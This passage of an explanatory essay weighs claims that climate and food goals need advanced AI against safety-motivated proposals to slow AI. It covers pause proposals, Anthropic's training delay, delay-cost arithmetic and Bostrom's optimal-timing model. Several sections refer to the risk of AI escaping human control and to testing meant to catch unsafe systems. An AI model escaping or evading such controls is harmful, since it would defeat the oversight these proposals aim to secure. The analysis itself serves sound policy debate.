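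The IEA expects recycling to supply close to 20% of key energy minerals by 2040, up from around 10% today. Carmakers have already reduced the need for cobalt by switching to lithium iron phosphate batteries. Smaller cars need smaller batteries. Copper is harder to replace, though thicker aluminium wires can replace it in many power lines.

Higher mineral prices would hurt some buyers much more than others. The IEA calculates that if battery materials tripled in price, electric cars and storage systems would cost only about 5% more. If rare earth prices tripled, an electric car would cost 0.1% more. Copper makes up 10 to 15% of the price of transformers and power cables, so if its price tripled and nothing else changed, they would cost 20 to 30% more. That would make electrification more expensive but not impossible. On this evidence, AI exploration is helpful, but nobody has shown that it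 is practically necessary.

### The bet of 1980

The economist Julian Simon thought that scarcity corrects itself, because high prices encourage people to find more of a material, use less of it or replace it. Factory-made substitutes, for example, replaced Chilean nitrate long before the deposits ran out. In 1980 Simon bet against Paul Ehrlich and two of his colleagues. Ehrlich had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*.

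Ehrlich's side chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides recorded how much of each $200 would buy. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but the metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

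Simon was right that a growing population doesn't necessarily make metals scarcer, but he was also lucky with the dates of his bet with Ehrlich. Metal prices were high in 1980, and a cartel that had been propping up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. If people had made the same bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, Ehrlich's side would have won about six times in ten.

It would also have won a shorter bet starting in January 2025. By the spring of 2026, copper had reached record prices and the price of tungsten had risen sixfold, according to the IEA. Tungsten bought for $200 would have been worth $1,200, more than all five metals had cost at the start. The IEA attributes the surge in tungsten and similar minerals to strong demand and new export controls. Using AI in exploration could not have led to a new mine in those sixteen months.

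## The use of these claims against slowing AI for safety

If the world needed advanced AI to find copper, clean up its power stations or feed its people, slowing that AI down would mean more warming and more hunger. Some of the people who build AI want to be able to slow it down anyway, because they fear it could escape human control. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). *Safety-motivated restraint* means slowing, pausing or limiting the development of advanced AI in order to reduce the danger from AI itself. The argument against it runs as follows:

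1. The world must stabilise its climate and feed everyone.
2. It can't do so without advanced AI.
3. Restraint delays advanced AI.
4. Restraint is therefore wrong, or costs too much.

### Who argues this way

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Andrew Ng replied on Twitter that the threats to humanity he had in mind were pandemics, climate change and asteroids. He wrote that AI would be a key part of the solution, so people who wanted humanity to survive should make AI go faster.

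The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used much stronger words that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He described AI as "a universal problem solver" and wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If people stop an AI from existing, he argued, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". His examples were disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, not hunger or climate change.

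Elsewhere in the manifesto, he contradicts the idea that climate goals require AI. He writes that the world already has a "silver bullet" for almost unlimited clean energy in nuclear fission. He also lists "sustainability" and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals among the ideas behind a campaign of "mass demoralization", so he hardly accepts the goals as governments have set them.

Andreessen names the Green Revolution as the technology that solved starvation, although the evidence that it raised incomes is much better than the evidence that it prevented a famine. He also thinks President Nixon was right to want 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. A thousand large reactors would have had more generating capacity than the entire United States had that year.

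Fortune (2023) responded that AI might also end lives, and asked who actually wanted to slow its use in research or health care. That was a fair question about the proposals of the time, but it understated the downside of slowing AI, because postponing a general-purpose system also postpones whatever that system would have done for science.

Eric Schmidt was answering a question about electricity when he made his bet on AI, and the "constraining" he rejected meant limits on AI's energy use. Andrew Beebe's essay in Heatmap weighs AI's climate benefits against its data centres' power use and carbon emissions. People could easily quote Schmidt's bet against a pause, but neither man was discussing whether AI might escape control.

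Climate was not the main objection when AI companies argued about a slowdown in September 2026. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to ensure its own safety. Jensen Huang thought market forces were enough and said "we don't need any new laws". Some who expect a great deal from AI were still open to slower progress. Sam Altman, who had predicted that AI would fix the climate, said that slower progress "will be well worth this cost". Demis Hassabis, who hopes AI will lead to a perfect battery, thought the call for a slowdown was going in the right direction.

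Dario Amodei, who called for the slowdown, still opposes a full stop. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has "great benefits", and he believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

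### What the speakers stand to gain

Marcus pointed out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and Andreessen and Beebe are investors.

Supporters of restraint have interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A rule that slowed every company equally would help the leader stay ahead. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but did not want the industry to police itself.

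The speakers' interests are a reason to check what they have left out, but they aren't evidence that the speakers are wrong. Schmidt gave no estimate of how much AI would cut emissions. Amodei called his company's latest delay "very substantial", and outside forecasters have estimated how much it will slow AI down.

### Do the goals require it?

These goals can be met to different degrees, which the word "must" in the argument obscures. Warming of 1.9°C is worse than 1.8°C and better than 2°C, and the world is already likely to pass 1.5°C. Delay increases the damage, so the useful question is by how much. Anyone who considers the goals absolute has just as much reason to fear an AI catastrophe, because it would also prevent the world from feeding everyone.

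Nobody has shown that advanced AI is practically necessary for these goals. The IEA based its estimate of emissions savings on existing applications, and the contrail and monsoon forecasts came from narrow models. The case for more advanced systems is stronger where the world lacks an affordable technology, as with carbon removal, but nobody knows whether they would succeed even there.

The argument against slowing AI can hold even if advanced AI is not indispensable to these goals. If AI would merely help, delaying it would still mean losing some of that help, and the loss might outweigh the gain in safety. But the argument then depends on weighing the two, and the length of the delay matters a great deal.

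### Which AI the proposals would delay

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised both. Its chief executive, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, makes a more detailed proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023).

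Amodei's November essay proposed a form of licensing in which governments could block the release or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this waiting period.

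Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The company wants time to protect the model from theft and to improve its *alignment*, or how reliably it behaves as people intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work and that its current models remain available.

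| Proposal | What it would hold back | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4, for at least six months | Existing systems and narrow models |
| Statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until it is safe and the public wants it | All weaker AI |
| Aguirre | Systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once | Systems that lack at least one of these features |
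| Amodei's licensing | Models that a government judges too dangerous | Models that it allows |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to build stronger ones, for 60 to 90 days | Its other uses |
| Anthropic's training delay | One model, by at least six weeks | Current models |

None of these proposals targets programs that forecast rain or predict stable crystals. These programs also need far less computing power than the systems that worry safety campaigners, so a licensing rule based on computing power would easily separate the two.

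A carelessly drafted law could still apply to narrow models. If a legislature defined AI as broadly as Boston Consulting Group did, it might require a licence for a model that forecasts wind. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying which systems the law covers, but the risk is a reason to read a bill's text before supporting it.

Research agents, such as the one that proposed a solar-cell material, are harder to classify. Anthropic's delay doesn't affect that agent, because the general-purpose model it used is already available. A much stronger successor would be general, highly capable and autonomous, so Aguirre would probably forbid it. If restraint slows the search for clean-energy materials, the most likely cause is the loss of agents of this kind.

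How long a proposal delays AI also depends on who takes part, because if one company stops, its rivals continue. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a forecasting model's estimate that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

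The same fact limits the benefit of acting alone. According to Fudan University, Anthropic warned in a report that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries. A pause that includes China and the United States could make the world safer, but it would also postpone more of AI's benefits.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want that larger pause. They would stop research on more capable AI as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. They expect that learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years. Of the proposals discussed here, theirs and the 2025 ban would sacrifice the most if advanced AI turned out to be as useful as its supporters hope.

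### What a year's delay would add to warming

The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes (Gt) of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. That gives a simple way to estimate the climate cost of a delay:

extra warming = years of delay × yearly saving (Gt) × 0.00045°C

The yearly saving is the amount AI would eventually save each year. A one-year delay loses that full amount even if the savings build up gradually, because the whole build-up shifts a year later. Suppose AI would save 1 Gt in its first year, 2 Gt in its second and 3 Gt in every year after that. Over five years, it would save 12 Gt. If it started a year late, it would save 9 Gt over the same period, so the delay would lose 3 Gt.

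People now emit roughly 42 Gt of carbon dioxide a year, including emissions from clearing forests. The lower rows of the table are based on the assumptions that advanced AI would end all these emissions and that nothing else would reduce them in the meantime.

| What the delay postpones | Length of delay | Extra CO₂ (Gt) | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IEA's potential savings, 1.4 Gt a year | 1 year | 1.4 | 0.0006°C |
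| The highest estimate from Stern's team, 5.4 Gt a year | 1 year | 5.4 | 0.0024°C |
| A complete end to emissions, 42 Gt a year | 3 days | 0.35 | 0.0002°C |
| A complete end to emissions | 5 months | 17.5 | 0.008°C |
| A complete end to emissions | 1 year | 42 | 0.02°C |
| A complete end to emissions | 10 years | 420 | 0.19°C |

Lifland estimates Anthropic's training delay at up to three days. He estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would postpone AI capable of nearly all office work by up to five months. The total delay is longer than the waiting period because the period applies again to each new model.

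The calculation mostly overstates the harm from slowing AI. The IEA's savings come from tools that already exist, and no proposal in the earlier table would remove those tools. Much of the 5.4 Gt is methane from livestock, which breaks down in the air, so the warming from a one-year delay would largely fade. The calculation also ignores emissions from data centres and faster economic growth. In the climate model by Ye and colleagues, AI made warming worse when climate policy was weak, which implies that a delay under those conditions would slightly reduce warming.

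But the calculation could understate the harm if delay leads to choices that are hard to reverse. A coal plant built during a one-year pause may run for forty years, and its owner might not have built it if a breakthrough had come earlier. A small amount of extra warming could also do lasting damage if it pushed an ice sheet or a forest past the point where it can recover.

A small change in temperature can also represent a lot of money. At $100 a tonne, close to the carbon price that Ye and colleagues recommend for 2050, emitting 42 Gt does $4.2 trillion of damage, and forgoing the IEA's 1.4 Gt of emissions cuts for a year costs $140 billion. These sums are large enough for governments to take seriously, but much smaller than the harm that advocates of slowing AI are trying to prevent.

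An AI powerful enough to end all emissions would probably make carbon removal cheaper too. At $50 a tonne, which looked barely affordable for governments, removing the extra 42 Gt would cost $2.1 trillion. The more powerful the AI that people expect, the more of the climate damage from waiting it could later undo.

### Delay can be costly without necessity

Opponents of slowing AI can make their case by showing that delay would be harmful, even if AI isn't indispensable. Semi-dwarf wheat and rice weren't strictly necessary, but Gollin and colleagues estimated that getting the new varieties ten years later would have lowered incomes in developing countries by 17%. Germany and Japan could do without their nuclear reactors, but closing them probably killed thousands of people. If advanced AI raised incomes even half as much as the Green Revolution did, pausing it for ten years to gain time would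 be very expensive.

Neither precedent fits exactly. The closures took away electricity that people relied on, while most proposals for restraint leave existing models running. The Green Revolution estimate describes a technology now known to be a success. Delaying leaded petrol by ten years would have prevented harm, but nobody cites that example when arguing for speed. Because nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will turn out more like the Green Revolution or leaded petrol, any estimate of the average effect of delaying it must include the chance that the delay prevents harm.

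The harm from delay may also fall on people who had no say in it. Poor farmers have more to lose from a bad monsoon than the engineers and officials who would decide on a pause, because they have fewer savings and less insurance, and many lack electricity or irrigation. The farmers who received AI forecasts in 2025 would have kept them under any of the proposals discussed here. But if stronger AI would have brought them cheaper power or better seeds, slowing its development would postpone those gains.

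A pause may also last longer than its supporters promise. Suppose governments agree to stop for one year, and there is a 10% chance that the pause turns into a thirty-year ban. The average delay is then:

0.9 × 1 year + 0.1 × 30 years = 3.9 years

Assuming AI would end all emissions, that small chance of a very long ban almost quadruples the expected extra warming, from 0.02 to about 0.07°C.

### Lives lost by waiting

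The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned about the dangers of AI, has made the most careful case that delaying AI would lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

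His simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live another 1,400. Suppose humanity has to choose between launching it now and never launching it, and a launch kills everyone with probability *x*. Launching gives people a longer life on average if:

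(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 97%. Nearly everyone would consider such a gamble insane, and Bostrom adjusts for this by assuming that people value the next forty years more than forty years in the distant future. But his main interest is in how long to wait. Each year of waiting lets researchers reduce the risk, but it also means that some people die before they can benefit. In his basic model, the best delay in years is:

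(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

The result depends heavily on the promise to end ageing. In the table below, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Bostrom considers the cases with 1,400 and 60 years of life left. The last row uses an invented figure for a superintelligence that improves only food supplies and the climate.

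| What success achieves | Years of life left | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends ageing | 1,400 | 97% | 8 months |
| Adds 20 years of life | 60 | 33% | 11 years |
| Adds 2 years through better food and climate | 42 | 5% | 29 years |

Hurrying makes sense when people stand to gain more than a thousand years of life, because dying just before the launch would be a terrible loss. If they would gain only two years, it is far more important to avoid a catastrophe that would cost them the forty they already have. The delay in the last row would be shorter if the calculation counted better living conditions, such as enough food, as well as longer lives. Even so, Bostrom's paper gives little support to an argument based on climate and food, so anyone who uses it against slowing AI has to defend Bostrom's hopes for medicine.

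Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore favor launching sooner. This is a serious challenge to wealthy, healthy people who recommend patience, but it depends on the gains reaching the poor. His model assumes that success helps everyone at once, but the benefits of most new technologies have spread slowly and unevenly.

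He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden afterwards. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce a ban, or keep extending a temporary one until it became permanent.

Yet Bostrom supports some pauses. He expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have the finished system and can test it. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before wide use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up some of its lead on extra precautions. Anthropic's delay resembles this, though it comes before training rather than after.

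The paper also leaves out everyone not yet born. In 2003 Bostrom showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that a full judgement must include other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65.

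### Getting the benefits from tools

Aguirre thinks the world can have most of AI's benefits without superintelligence. He wants to close the "gates" to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and to continue building what he calls Tool AI, which includes narrow scientific models, general systems that answer questions but don't act on their own, and combinations of programs that people can supervise. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he writes that by keeping the gates closed "we may lose surprisingly little".

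He argues that the world can do better nuclear physics by giving its existing physicists better tools, so it doesn't need AI to be a nuclear physicist. He describes climate change as fundamentally a coordination problem, in which no country can move first without putting itself at a disadvantage, and suggests that AI might help people reach agreements. Reaching them would require better institutions more than superhuman intelligence.

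Most of the measured results on climate and food support his view so far, because they came from tools he would allow. But "surprisingly little" is his judgement, and he gives no figure for how much longer people using those tools would take to make carbon removal cheap or fusion practical. He concedes that cures for all diseases would arrive later and calls this "a real cost".

The line between a tool and a forbidden system has also become harder to draw. Aguirre would allow general systems at a human level but not above it. By 2026, general-purpose models were already scoring higher than people on some of the hardest tests, and companies were running them for long periods without supervision. Imposing this limit now might restrict systems that scientists already use, so it would have greater drawbacks than it appeared to have in 2023.

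Better tools would also change Bostrom's calculation. He notes that if doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. Similarly, every narrow model that makes clean energy cheaper or harvests more secure reduces what the world would lose during a pause.

### What waiting can teach

Aguirre argues that waiting has an "enormous asymmetric benefit". If people wait until they can build superintelligence safely, he says, almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards, but a catastrophe could leave nobody to enjoy them. "Almost everyone" is accurate for a short pause, since about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of humanity. Over twenty years, the total passes 1.2 billion, which makes Bostrom's objection much harder to answer.

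The value of a pause depends on what people learn from it. Suppose a new system has a 5% chance of being unsafe. If it is safe, it brings benefits worth $100 trillion, and if it is unsafe it does $1,000 trillion of damage, roughly ten years of the world's income. Releasing it at once is worth, on average:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = $45 trillion

Now suppose a company first spends a year testing it, which costs $4.2 trillion in extra climate damage if the system is safe. The tests catch half of all unsafe systems and never reject a safe one:

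0.95 × (100 − 4.2) − 0.025 × 1,000 = $66 trillion

Testing is well worth the delay here. If the tests caught nothing, the year's delay would lower the average to $41 trillion. With these figures, the delay is worthwhile if the tests catch at least 8% of unsafe systems. A real delay would also postpone benefits in medicine and other fields, so the tests would have to catch a larger share.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. He finds that developers do better if they let repeated tests decide when to launch than if they fix a date in advance. Testing lets them launch a system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. He adds that this works only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results. In his model, long pauses in which safety research makes little progress gain almost nothing unless the risk is extremely high.

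A pause in AI development would show how far the world can get without stronger AI. If solar power, batteries and carbon prices kept cutting emissions while developers tested their systems, the claim that climate goals depend on advanced AI would look weaker. If progress stalled because researchers could not find an affordable way to remove carbon or store energy for weeks, governments would have better reason to accept some risk from AI.
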